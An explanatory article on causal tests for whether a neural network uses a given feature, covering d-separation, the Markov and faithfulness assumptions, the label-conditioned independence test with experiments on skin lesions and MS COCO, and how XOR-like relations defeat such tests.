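# Testing whether a neural network uses a feature: the causal assumptions and where they fail

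## What it means to ask whether a trained model uses a feature

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mole or similar mark and returns a diagnosis, such as melanoma, or a score for one. Older classifiers used measurements that dermatologists had chosen, such as the asymmetry of the lesion and the sharpness of its border, so anyone could look up what went into a decision. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights using labelled examples, which also determines which features of the picture affect the output, but nobody writes those features down. A feature here is any quantity that one can compute from an input or record with it, such as the brightness of the image, the position of the lesion, or the age of the patient.

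Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, examined two leading types of skin-lesion classifier and reported that both use the patient's age. A network can estimate age from the photograph, for example from body hair. A doctor might accept this use of age because older people get more skin cancer, or might worry that the classifier will miss melanomas in young people. Either way, the claim that the classifier uses age needs a test, and the obvious test does not work.

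### Why correlation cannot answer the question

A correlation between age and the classifier's output over many patients doesn't show that the classifier uses age. Suppose that 30 per cent of the older patients in some collection have melanoma, compared with 10 per cent of the younger ones. Suppose also that 90 per cent of melanomas and 10 per cent of harmless lesions have an irregular border, regardless of the patient's age. A classifier that flags every lesion with an irregular border and responds to nothing else will flag 34 per cent of the older patients (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 18 per cent of the younger ones (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Its output correlates with age, but it would give each photograph the same answer whatever the patient's age. Any reasonably accurate classifier will show a correlation like this, because melanoma is more common in the older patients and the classifier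 flags melanomas more often than harmless lesions.

*Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2019) gives the example of red circles and green squares. A classifier that recognises only shape will still have an output that correlates with colour. Concluding from that correlation that the classifier uses colour would be a false positive, in which an unused feature is reported as used. A false negative is a used feature reported as unused.

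The mistake affects some methods for removing bias, which train a network until its internal representation of the input is statistically independent of the unwanted variable. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, objects that this criterion is too strict, since a classifier can ignore the variable and still fail it. The border-only classifier above would fail, because passing would require it to flag older and younger patients equally often, although the disease is three times as common among the older ones.

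### Three meanings of "uses"

Part of the difficulty lies in the verb. "The model uses age" can mean at least three things.

- **The function depends on the feature.** There are two inputs that differ in age alone and that receive different outputs. One such pair is enough. This is the sense that "used feature" has from here on.
- **Information about the feature reaches the output.** Someone who sees the output can guess the patient's age better than someone who does not. In statistical terms, age and output are dependent.
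- **Changing the feature changes the output on average.** If one could make every patient in the collection older and leave everything else alone, the mean score would move.

In ordinary cases, a model that uses a feature in one of these three senses uses it in all three. A classifier that adds a little to every older patient's score, for example, uses age in all three senses. The border-only classifier uses age only in the second sense. Its output carries information about age through the disease, but its function does not depend on age, and making patients older would not change its output.

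Reimers describes a game in which the meanings differ in the opposite way. A player guesses a number from one to six, someone rolls a fair die, and the player wins if the two match. Suppose the player guesses four and the die shows five. A guess of five would have won, so the result of that round depends on the guess. But a player who always guesses five wins one round in six on average, the same as a player who always guesses four. The guess therefore carries no information about winning, and changing it does not change the average result.

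The second and third meanings can also lead to different conclusions. Imagine a classifier that gives every younger patient a score of 0.5, and gives older patients 0.9 if the border is irregular and 0.1 if it is regular. If half the lesions in each age group have irregular borders, the mean score is 0.5 in both groups. Age has no average effect, but anyone who sees a score of 0.5 can tell that the patient is young.

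Much of the trouble with tests for feature use comes from measuring use in one of these senses and reporting it in another. In the skin-lesion study, for example, one of the three statistical tests, partial correlation, detects only linear relations. Reimers and colleagues explain that it detects a feature that counts for or against a diagnosis but misses one that only makes the classifier's decisions more or less clear-cut. They consider this an advantage for their purpose, and it may well be one. But a "no" from this test answers something close to the third question, and a reader could easily mistake it for an answer to the first. They also say that their framework cannot detect an effect on individuals that leaves the distribution over all individuals unchanged, as in the case of the dice player.

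### A causal model with four variables

We need a description of how the variables affect one another to determine when a correlation shows that a network uses a feature. A structural causal model provides this description as a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms represent everything left out of the model and are independent of one another. The lesion example needs four variables: age A, the true label L (melanoma or not), the border B, and the classifier's prediction P.

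```
A = U_A
L = f_L(A, U_L)
B = f_B(L, U_B)
P = f_P(B)    or    P = f_P(A, B)
```

The U terms are noise. The last line has no U term because a trained network normally computes its output from its input without adding randomness. That line has two versions, and asking whether the network uses the feature means asking which version is true.

The causal graph is a drawing of these equations, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here the graph is A → L → B → P, possibly with another arrow, A → P. No variable may influence itself, even through other variables, so the arrows never form a loop.

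The arrows are defined in terms of interventions. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a chosen value and leave all the other equations unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X makes a difference to Y for at least one setting of all the other variables. This is almost the same as the first meaning of "uses". We can't tell from the arrow A → P how often age matters, in which direction, or whether its effect would show up in an average.

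We can learn less about causes from observation than from intervention. Reimers gives the example of two systems, one that computes Y from X plus noise and one that computes X from Y plus noise, with the numbers chosen so that both produce exactly the same joint distribution. No amount of observation could distinguish the two, but changing X changes Y only in the first. A trained classifier doesn't have this ambiguity. Its prediction can't change the photograph, so any causal arrow between age and prediction must run from age to prediction.

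The arrows into P, which describe the classifier, are also distinct from the arrows into L, which describe the disease. A good predictor may depend on things that do not cause what it predicts. Goudet, Kalainathan and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Learning Functional Causal Models with Generative Neural Networks*. X is a cause of Y, with Y = 0.5X + noise, and Z is an effect of Y, with Z = Y + noise. If X and all the noise terms are uniform between 0 and 1, the best least-squares prediction of Y is 0.25X + 0.5Z. The predictor uses Z, and gives it more weight than X, even though Z does not cause Y.

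### Paths, and how to block them

A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path can carry statistical dependence depends on the variables between its ends. Reimers explains the main cases with children's shoes and the dice game.

Among schoolchildren, larger shoe size goes with better handwriting. Neither influences the other, but age affects both. The graph is shoe size ← age → handwriting, and age is a common cause, or confounder. The path is open, so shoe size and handwriting are dependent. Among children of the same age, the dependence disappears because fixing age blocks the path. Similarly, in a chain such as A → L → B, A and B are dependent until L is held fixed.

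A collider is a variable at which two arrows meet head to head. In the dice game, the graph is guess → win ← die. The guess and the die are independent, and the path between them is blocked. But among games the player won, someone who knows that the guess was five can deduce that the die showed five. Holding the collider fixed, here by considering only wins, opens the path and makes the guess and the die dependent. Fixing a descendant of the collider, meaning any variable downstream of it, can have the same effect.

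The general rule is called d-separation. Suppose we hold a set of variables Z fixed. Z blocks a path if the path contains either a non-collider that is in Z or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them.

In the lesion graph, the only path from age to prediction apart from the arrow in doubt is A → L → B → P. Holding the label fixed blocks it. The numbers agree: among patients with melanoma the border-only classifier flags 90 per cent of the old and 90 per cent of the young, and among the rest 10 per cent of each. This is the idea behind the label-conditioned test, which calls a feature used if it and the prediction are still dependent among inputs with the same label. (Reimers draws the arrow between label and feature the other way round, because that model generates examples by picking a label first. The label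 is a non-collider in both versions, so fixing it blocks the path in both.)

### The three assumptions

Three assumptions connect the causes in the graph to the probabilities in the data. Below, "X ⊥ Y | Z" means that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, so they carry no information about each other once Z is held fixed.

Under the **causal Markov condition**, a variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given its direct causes. In symbols, X ⊥ ND(X) | PA(X), where PA(X) are the direct causes ("parents") of X and ND(X) are the variables not downstream of it. Equivalently, if Z d-separates X and Y in the causal graph, then X ⊥ Y | Z. In the schoolchildren example, shoe size doesn't help predict handwriting among children of the same age, so Pr(shoe size, handwriting | age) = Pr(shoe size | age) × Pr(handwriting | age).

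**Causal faithfulness** is the converse of the causal Markov condition. It assumes that the data contain only the independences the graph requires, so if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Z d-separates X and Y. (This is unrelated to whether an explanation is "faithful" to a model.) Suppose a classifier computes its score as 0.8B + 0.1A, where B is 1 for an irregular border and A is 1 for an older patient. Among patients with melanoma, the average score is 0.72 for the younger and 0.82 for the older. The arrow from age to prediction therefore produces a dependence in the data, and faithfulness assumes that every open path does.

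The dice game violates it because there is an arrow from guess to win but no dependence between them. *Graphical Causal Models* describes such cases as needing an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probabilities, which almost any change would destroy. Loading the die would be enough, because some guesses would then win more often than others. Still, fair dice and deliberately balanced datasets are not rare.

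**No hidden common causes**, also called causal sufficiency, means that every shared cause of the variables in the model is itself in the model. In symbols, with V as the set of variables, there is no W outside V such that W → X and W → Y for two different members X and Y of V. For example, the set {shoe size, handwriting} violates this assumption because age affects both and is missing. Adding age fixes the problem if nothing else causes two of the three.

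The first and third assumptions are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reports a theorem of Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma that the Markov condition holds if each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. A hidden common cause makes the noise terms dependent. If we leave age out of the school example, the noise terms of shoe size and handwriting both contain it, so the two variables are dependent even though the graph has no arrows. Reimers points out that hidden causes can't interfere with a neural network's training and prediction, because these are algorithms and nothing unknown can affect their output. Hidden causes could still affect how the photographs and labels came about, and the 2019 paper by Reimers and colleagues simply assumes that the true label is the only source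 of confounding there.

### Reichenbach's principle, and what it leaves out

The Markov condition is related to an older principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, he proposed that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, so that Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B), then one causes the other or they have a common cause. Holding the common cause fixed makes the correlation disappear. Reichenbach's term for this is that the common cause "screens off" one event from the other.

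Reichenbach's own example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, the food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, independently of the other. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on 2.89 per cent of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The correlation disappears when nights with tainted food are considered separately from the rest, since both actors are ill on 64 per cent of the tainted nights (0.8 × 0.8) and 1 per cent of the others (0.1 × 0.1).

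The principle follows from the Markov condition. If X and Y are dependent with nothing held fixed, then the empty set does not d-separate them, so at least one path between them is open, which means it contains no collider. Such a path either runs in one direction from end to end, so that one variable causes the other, or runs from a common cause to both X and Y. Reimers adds that when someone has selected the data, the dependence may instead come from holding a collider fixed, as with the games that the player won.

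The Markov condition specifies when variables must be independent but never entails that they are dependent. We can therefore use it to infer a connection from dependence, but neither it nor Reichenbach's principle lets us infer the absence of a connection from independence. That inference requires faithfulness. The philosopher David Papineau also pairs Reichenbach's principle with faithfulness, and he specifies that two quantities with only a common effect do not count as causally linked.

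The two possible verdicts of a feature-use test therefore rest on different assumptions. Concluding that the model uses age requires the Markov condition and confidence that we have blocked every path except the arrow A → P. An unnoticed common cause could make this conclusion a false positive. Concluding that the model does not use age requires faithfulness. If faithfulness fails, this conclusion may be a false negative, however large the sample. Reimers calls the faithfulness assumption "much stronger" than Reichenbach's principle and notes that philosophers have discussed it less.

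Reimers and colleagues adopted both assumptions in 2019 because together they make independence in the data equivalent to d-separation in the graph. They warn in the same paper that the assumptions can fail in situations as simple as an XOR gate (a function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1), a trivial function or effects that cancel out. XOR and cancellation violate faithfulness, so they can make the test wrongly conclude that a feature is not used. In the later thesis, Reimers accepts that the test will miss some used features for this reason, but considers examples like the XOR gate uncommon in deep learning. That judgement is about the networks and data people usually work with, and the test cannot show whether a given network is an exception.

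## Testing a feature against the prediction with the true label held fixed

Reimers and colleagues designed the label-conditioned test partly for climate science, where a network's input may be a grid of sea surface temperatures and a quantity such as the mean or variance of the whole grid is likely to matter more than any single value. They wanted a test that could handle such features and avoid the false positives that correlation produces. To find one, they drew a causal graph of the whole process, including the network's training, and looked for a variable that blocks every path between the feature and the prediction except the direct one.

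### From a learning method to a graph

The graph starts from a description of machine learning as two functions. The training function T takes a training set TS of labelled examples and returns the weights W. The inference function F takes a new input and the weights, and returns the prediction P.

```
W = T(TS)
P = F(input, W)
```

In linear regression, T finds the best coefficients, and F multiplies them by the input. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, T just stores the training set, while F finds the stored examples closest to the new input and combines their labels. For a deep network, T is usually random, because training starts from random weights and draws examples in random order.

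The next step is to divide the input into the feature under test, X, and the remaining features, X̄. The value of X can come from a formula, a human annotator, or a second, simpler model. Reimers imagines a classifier that tells American crows from fish crows, and a researcher who suspects it uses water in the background. The researcher could compare the lower half of each picture with a plain blue image, mark the water by hand, or train a small model to detect it. The last two options add some noise to X, since annotators may know things the picture does not show and the small model will make mistakes.

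In the 2019 paper, X̄ is the set of all features that are independent of X given the label. With the label written as L, the graph has these arrows:

```
L → TS → W → P
L → X̄ → P
L → X
X → P    (the arrow in doubt)
```

The label comes first because of how people collect data. For example, someone decides to photograph a dog and then takes the picture, so the label determines which pictures, and therefore which features, are likely. Strictly speaking, L stands for the distribution of inputs that carry a given label. In a classification task, fixing the label fixes that distribution.

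Three paths connect X to P:

- X → P, the direct path, which exists only if the network uses X
- X ← L → X̄ → P, through the remaining features
- X ← L → TS → W → P, through the training set and the weights

On both indirect paths the arrows point away from L, so L is a non-collider and holding it fixed blocks them. It is not a collider on any path, so holding it fixed opens nothing new. Since the prediction cannot influence the feature, only the direct path can explain any dependence between X and P that remains among inputs with the same label. This gives the rule:

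```
X is used if X and P are dependent given L
```

The main reason for holding the label fixed is the path through the remaining features. In a test of a single trained network, the weights are the same for every input, so they can't carry information from X to P. Reimers also checks some variants of the graph, such as one where the training function has no randomness or one where the network uses no feature except X. The paths change slightly, but fixing the label still blocks all the indirect ones.

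Reimers illustrates the rule with ten linemen and ten wide receivers from American football. The linemen are much heavier and slower over 40 yards. Across all twenty players, weight and sprint time have a correlation of 0.94, so the output of a classifier that uses only weight will correlate strongly with sprint time. But the correlation between the two features is only −0.11 among the linemen and 0.06 among the receivers. Holding position fixed therefore removes almost all the evidence that the classifier uses sprint time.

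### What the test offers, and what it takes for granted

A researcher records the feature, the true label and the prediction for each input, then runs a statistical test of conditional independence. The test returns a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much dependence in the sample if the feature and the prediction were independent given the true label. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the researcher concludes that the network uses the feature.

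Most earlier methods needed more than this. A saliency map scores the importance of each pixel in an image, and many saliency methods compute the scores from the network's gradients, which requires access to its weights. Other methods replace patches of the image and record how the prediction changes, which requires new predictions on altered images. Reimers, Runge and Denzler compared these methods with their own in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They point out that a saliency map can highlight a bird's yellow markings but not show whether their size or colour matters. It can't highlight an object's position, because position is a function of the whole image rather than a part of it.

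TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) describes the network as a whole. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes, and checks whether moving in that direction changes the output. However, it needs access to those activations, and Reimers and colleagues cite a report that it can't deal with confounding. The label-conditioned test treats the network as a black box, works for any feature that has a value for each input, and accounts for the label as a confounder. It can't suggest features to test, so Reimers and colleagues recommend using it alongside saliency maps, which can show where to look for them.

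Changing a feature directly would avoid the need to reason from dependence, but it is not always clear how. Making a skin lesion less symmetrical would also change its area, its border and probably its average colour, and there are infinitely many ways to do it. The label-conditioned test uses the lesions as they are. (The group has since worked on interventions too: Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property of an individual input step by step.)

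Another convenience is that nobody has to list or measure the remaining features. X̄ appears in the graph but not in the calculation. This is a great advantage with images, which have an unlimited number of features, but it also makes it easy to forget what the definition of X̄ requires. (The 2020 paper defines X̄ as the features independent of X, without the words "given the label". Since the label influences both, only the 2019 definition fits the graph.)

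For example, Reimers takes the red value of an image's top-left pixel as X, and puts that pixel's green and blue values in X̄ because computing them does not involve the red value. In real photographs, though, a brighter pixel usually has more of all three colours, even among pictures with the same label, so the green value is not independent of the red one. A network that used only green could therefore appear to use red. The graph is correct only if each feature the network uses is either X itself or independent of X given the label.

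The test also can't distinguish between features that carry the same information. If a network computes a function of x³, one could equally well say it uses x, since each determines the other. Reimers and colleagues argue that no method should try to choose between such features.

### Recovering one number from an 8 by 8 field

The first experiment, from 2019, used artificial data for which the right answers were supposed to be clear. Each input was an 8 by 8 field of numbers, generated by

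a_ij = α · ε_ij + β,

where the 64 values ε_ij are independent noise from a standard normal distribution, and α and β are drawn anew for each field, uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to recover α, which controls how widely the numbers are spread. The candidate features were the sample mean of the field, which says almost nothing about α, and its sample standard deviation, which is a very good estimate of it.

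Besides an oracle that returned the true α, Reimers and colleagues tested three estimators: the sample standard deviation, a small convolutional network trained for 200,000 steps, and a linear estimator, meaning a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. They trained the network and the linear estimator on 20,000 examples, then used all three estimators to make predictions for 10,000 new ones. The threshold was 0.01.

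| Estimator | Mean squared error | p-value for the mean | p-value for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0026 | 0.5137 | 0.0014 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0153 | 0.4576 | 0.0091 |
| Linear | 0.0840 | 0.0052 | 0.3710 |

The test therefore indicates that the first two estimators use the standard deviation and not the mean, and that the linear estimator uses the mean and not the standard deviation, as Reimers and colleagues expected. The result for the convolutional network is the most interesting of the three, because nobody had programmed the network to compute a standard deviation.

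Still, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network's p-value of 0.0091 is only just below the threshold. With the threshold of 0.001 that the same researchers later used for photographs, the test would not have identified any feature as used, even for the estimator that is identical to the standard deviation. Part of the difficulty is that α is continuous. No two fields have exactly the same α, so the test can't compare inputs with the same label, as it could when the labels were melanoma and harmless lesion. Reimers and colleagues call conditional independence testing with continuous variables a hard problem and advise choosing a statistical test that suits the data.

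The linear estimator also shows that a "used" verdict may mean little in practice. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so each number in the field is uncorrelated with α, and no weighted sum of them can help to estimate it. Always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of about 0.0833, slightly better than the linear estimator's 0.0840. Reimers says in the thesis that any use the estimator makes of the mean is an accident of its training examples. The test detected this use, but a low p-value does not measure how much a feature matters.

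The other verdict on the linear estimator depends on what "uses" means. Reimers and colleagues say that it can't use the standard deviation, since a weighted sum can't compute one. Suppose, though, that the field had only two numbers, with weights 0.3 and 0.1. The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 give an output of 0.22. Moving them apart to 0.7 and 0.3 doubles the standard deviation, leaves the mean at 0.5, and raises the output to 0.24. With the two numbers swapped, the same change lowers the output from 0.18 to 0.16. The effects cancel on average, but changing the standard deviation changes the output in each case. If a used feature is defined in terms of the model's function, a linear estimator with unequal weights does use the standard deviation, and the test result (p = 0.3710) is a false negative.

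### Boxes and crosses

The 2020 paper includes an experiment whose answer anyone can check by looking at the network's weights. The task was to tell small images of a box from those of a cross. Dark pixels had the value 0 and light ones 0.9, with random noise between 0 and 0.1 added independently to each pixel. The classifier compared a single 3 by 2 filter with every patch of the image, and its output depended only on the best match, so it had to learn one small pattern. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly.

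Seven 3 by 2 patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to solve the task. Reimers and colleagues measured how strongly each pattern appeared in each image and compared this with the network's output. The r² values, which give the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other explains, ranged from 0.978 to 1.000. A researcher who relied on correlation would have concluded that the network used all seven.

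The researchers then held the label fixed, using partial correlation because the relations in this example are linear. The pattern that matched the filter had a p-value of 0.000 to three decimal places. The other six had p-values from 0.384 to 0.980, above the threshold of 0.05.

The test works here because images with the same label, box or cross, differ only in their noise. Among the boxes, the output rises and falls with the noise in the pixels that the filter matches, and the other patterns do not follow the output closely enough for the test to detect. This is a clear success for the method, particularly since six unused patterns at a threshold of 0.05 would give at least one false positive about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. It is also a favourable case, because the network has one filter, the relations are linear, and independent noise in every pixel lets the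 features vary considerably within each class.

### Everyday photographs

In the same 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues tested two then-recent classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined objects from 80 classes. Both classifiers give each photograph a score for every class. For each class, the researchers tested whether the score depended on the object's area or on various aspects of its position. They used a test that can detect non-linear relations and, because they ran so many tests, a significance threshold of 0.001.

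| Feature | ML-GCN: classes out of 80 | SRN: classes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

The difference between vertical and horizontal position makes sense because ML-GCN's training included random left-to-right flips of the photographs, which make the side on which an object appears of little use to a network. Chance can't explain the larger numbers either. If a classifier used none of these features, 80 tests at a threshold of 0.001 would produce a false positive for a given feature in fewer than one in ten repetitions of the whole experiment.

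Concluding that ML-GCN uses vertical position in 51 classes also requires assuming that only the label links an object's position to the other things the network responds to. This is doubtful in photographs, because how high an object appears in the frame depends partly on its distance from the camera and on the kind of scene.

The negative results are harder to interpret. For ML-GCN, the test detected no use of area in seven classes: sheep, elephant, bear, giraffe, kite, toaster and hairdryer. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise animals by a part such as the eyes, and toasters and hairdryers by their surroundings. But toasters and hairdryers each appear in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 images per class, so the test may have had too little data to detect any use of area.

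In at least 26 classes, ML-GCN seems to use an object's vertical position but not whether the object is in the top or bottom half, even though an object can't move from one half to the other without changing its vertical position. A likely explanation is that the half contains less information than the exact position, so its dependence on the score was too weak to pass the threshold.

Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN to SRN because it relied on area in more classes and on position in fewer. The table gives this some support, but it counts the classes that passed a threshold and does not show how large the effects were. A difference as small as 51 versus 54 could come from a few classes close to the threshold.

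### Which assumption each verdict needs

The 2019 paper relies on both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, while the 2020 paper relies only on Reichenbach's principle. The label is the only common cause of X and P in the graph, so if X and P are still dependent when the label is fixed, the network uses X.

The argument is sound if the graph is right, but it supports no conclusion when the test finds no dependence. The 2020 paper still reports several features as not relevant, including area for the seven classes above, some markings that ornithologists use to tell two sparrows apart, and lesion symmetry in a classifier's melanoma score.

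Each of these verdicts requires two further steps. First, the researcher must infer from a high p-value that X and P are independent given the label, although a small sample or an unsuitable test could also produce a high p-value. Then the researcher must assume faithfulness to conclude that there is no arrow. The 2020 argument does not include this assumption, and without it the method can only show that a network uses a feature or leave the question open. In the thesis, Reimers again derives the rule only from dependence to use.

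Work on algorithmic fairness shows why the missing step matters. Independence of X and P given the label is the same condition as "equalized odds", which requires a classifier to have the same error rates in every group. Developers can sometimes meet this condition by giving each group its own threshold for a positive decision. The classifier then takes group membership as an input, and some people would get a different decision if their group changed. Yet the label-conditioned test would indicate that the classifier does not use group membership, because the developers chose the thresholds to remove the dependence that the test measures.

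Reimers and colleagues warned in 2019 that the assumptions can fail "even in simple situations such as an XOR-gate". They also say the assumptions are hard to check, so it is difficult to know whether the method suits a given predictor.

XOR breaks faithfulness but not the Markov condition. Suppose a prediction P is the XOR of two independent fair bits, X and Z, so the graph is X → P ← Z. The Markov condition requires X and Z to be independent, which they are, and doesn't require X and P to be dependent. But X and P are also independent, despite the arrow between them, and faithfulness rules out this extra independence. Faithfulness also fails, while the Markov condition still holds, when influences along two paths exactly cancel.

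Researchers who infer causal graphs from data classify these cases the same way. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2021), in *A weaker faithfulness assumption based on triple interactions*, list XOR connections, deterministic functions and cancelling paths as violations of faithfulness, and propose a weaker assumption to replace it. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026) write in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions* that discovery methods based on weaker versions of faithfulness can still miss XOR-type relations, in which a variable is independent of each of several others on its own but depends on each of them once the rest are held fixed.

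## Exclusive-or: features that matter only in combination

Let X1 and X2 be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let a classifier output P = X1 XOR X2. The four possible inputs are equally likely.

| X1 | X2 | P | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

P is 0 in one of the two rows where X1 is 0 and 1 in the other, and the same is true of the two rows where X1 is 1. The chance that P = 1 is therefore 1/2 for either value of X1, so P is independent of X1, and likewise of X2. Yet flipping either bit changes the output in every row. A test that compares X1 with P will miss this, however many inputs it uses. Measuring only the average effect of flipping X1 will miss it too, because the output rises as often as it falls.

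The dice game has the same structure, since the guess decides who wins but does not change the odds. If a coin replaces the die, the game is XOR with the output reversed, because the player wins when the guess and the flip match.

Because the die is fair, the guess alone has no detectable effect on winning, however the player chooses. If the die were loaded to show five on 25 per cent of rolls and each other number on 15 per cent, a guess of five would win 25 per cent of the time and any other guess 15 per cent, a difference that a test could detect.

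### How fair the other bit has to be

The same goes for XOR. Let X2 be 1 with probability q. When X1 is 0, P equals X2, and when X1 is 1, P is the opposite of X2. This gives

```
Pr(P = 1 | X1 = 0) = q
Pr(P = 1 | X1 = 1) = 1 − q
difference         = 1 − 2q
```

The difference is zero only if q is exactly 0.5, but a small difference takes a lot of data to detect. If half the inputs have X1 = 1, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 needs roughly 8/(1 − 2q)² inputs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

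| q | Pr(P = 1) when X1 = 0 | Pr(P = 1) when X1 = 1 | Size of gap | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | about 20,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | about 200 |

With the threshold of 0.001 that Reimers and colleagues used for photographs, the last two numbers slightly more than double.

The formula does not include the frequency of X1. Marx and colleagues point out that if X1 is biased and X2 is fair, X1 remains undetectable even though X2 can be detected.

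They also cite a proof that exact violations of faithfulness have measure zero in two common families of causal models. Roughly, a q picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. The proof offers limited reassurance, because a researcher with 5,000 inputs is unlikely to detect the gap at q = 0.51, and people who assemble datasets often balance them on purpose, for example by including equal numbers of men and women.

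### What fixing the label does

The result of the label-conditioned test depends on what the label is.

Suppose first that the label equals X1 XOR X2 for 90 per cent of inputs and is wrong, at random, for the other 10 per cent, and that the network has learned the XOR itself. Among inputs labelled 1, the chance that P = 1 is then 0.9 whether X1 is 0 or 1, so the test still does not detect X1. This is the most worrying case, because a network is most likely to learn an XOR when its training labels follow one.

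Fixing this label also makes near misses harder to detect. With q = 0.6, the chance that P = 1 over all inputs differs by 0.2 between X1 = 0 and X1 = 1. Among inputs labelled 1, that chance is about 0.93 when X1 is 0 and 0.86 when X1 is 1, a gap of 0.07. Detecting the smaller gap takes about three times as many inputs.

Suppose both bits are fair again and the label is X1 AND X2, while the network still outputs the XOR. The first three rows of the table have the label 0. In those rows, the probability that P = 1 is 1/2 when X1 is 0 and 1 when X1 is 1, so the test correctly detects that the network uses X1.

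The test succeeds here partly by luck. Among inputs labelled 0, X1 = 1 implies X2 = 0, so fixing the label makes the two bits dependent. This violates the test's causal graph, which requires the remaining features to be independent of X1 given the label. A classifier that outputs X2 would also seem to use X1, because among these inputs the probability that P = 1 would be 1/2 when X1 = 0 and 0 when X1 = 1.

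The noisy XOR label creates an even stronger dependence between the bits. Among inputs labelled 1, a classifier that outputs X2 returns 1 for 90 per cent of the inputs with X1 = 0 and 10 per cent of those with X1 = 1. So with this label, the test wrongly indicates that this classifier uses X1 and that a classifier computing the XOR does not.

### Testing features together

One fix is to treat the pair (X1, X2) as a single feature with four values and test whether P depends on it. For XOR, the pair determines the output, so a small sample is enough. A positive result shows that the network uses at least one of the two bits, but it doesn't show which, because a classifier that outputs X2 would also pass.

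A more specific repair is to test X1 while holding both X2 and the label fixed. P equals X1 among inputs with X2 = 0 and is the opposite of X1 among inputs with X2 = 1, so the dependence is now as strong as it can be in both groups. This also removes the false positive, because the output of a classifier that returns X2 does not vary once X2 is fixed. The repair needs some noise in the label. If the label were exactly X1 XOR X2, then the label and X2 together would determine X1, and there would be no inputs with different values of X1 to compare.

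One could also test X1 XOR X2 as a single feature. But all these fixes require the researcher to think of X2, and part of the appeal of the label-conditioned test was that the researcher didn't have to list the remaining features.

Marx and colleagues turn the idea of fixing a partner into an assumption that can replace faithfulness. Under faithfulness, two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever else one holds fixed. The weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, also allows for arrows that become visible only when one particular further variable is fixed. It relies on a relation between three variables. X is "2-associated" with the pair {Y, Z} if, whichever other variables S one holds fixed,

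- X and Y are dependent given Z and S,
- X and Z are dependent given Y and S, and
- Y and Z are dependent given X and S.

Under this assumption, whenever an arrow joins X and Y, either X and Y are dependent given every set of other variables, or X is 2-associated with some pair that includes Y. The pair must come from X's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The XOR of two fair bits with a noisy output satisfies this assumption but violates faithfulness.

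Marx and colleagues prove that, under the causal Markov condition, one of three such variables must be a collider between the other two. The data alone are generally not enough to tell which one, because with fair bits the three variables of a noisy XOR are statistically interchangeable. But in a trained network the prediction cannot cause the features, so it must be the collider, and the network uses both features.

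They also adapt a search algorithm called Grow and Shrink, which looks for the Markov blanket of a target variable. The original starts with an empty set and adds any variable that is dependent on the target given the variables already in the set. With XOR, it adds neither bit, because each is independent of the target until the other is in the set. The adapted version also adds a variable if it becomes dependent on the target once a second variable is fixed. In the last phase, both versions discard any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of the set. The adapted version keeps X1 in this phase because X2 is in the set by then.

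### Three bits and more

Fixing one partner is not enough for parity of three bits, where P is 1 if an odd number of X1, X2 and X3 are 1. If the bits are fair and independent, knowing X1 and X2 does not help predict P, because X3 is equally likely to flip the output or leave it unchanged. P is therefore independent of every single bit and every pair of bits, so testing pairs jointly detects no dependence, and neither does testing X1 with X2 fixed.

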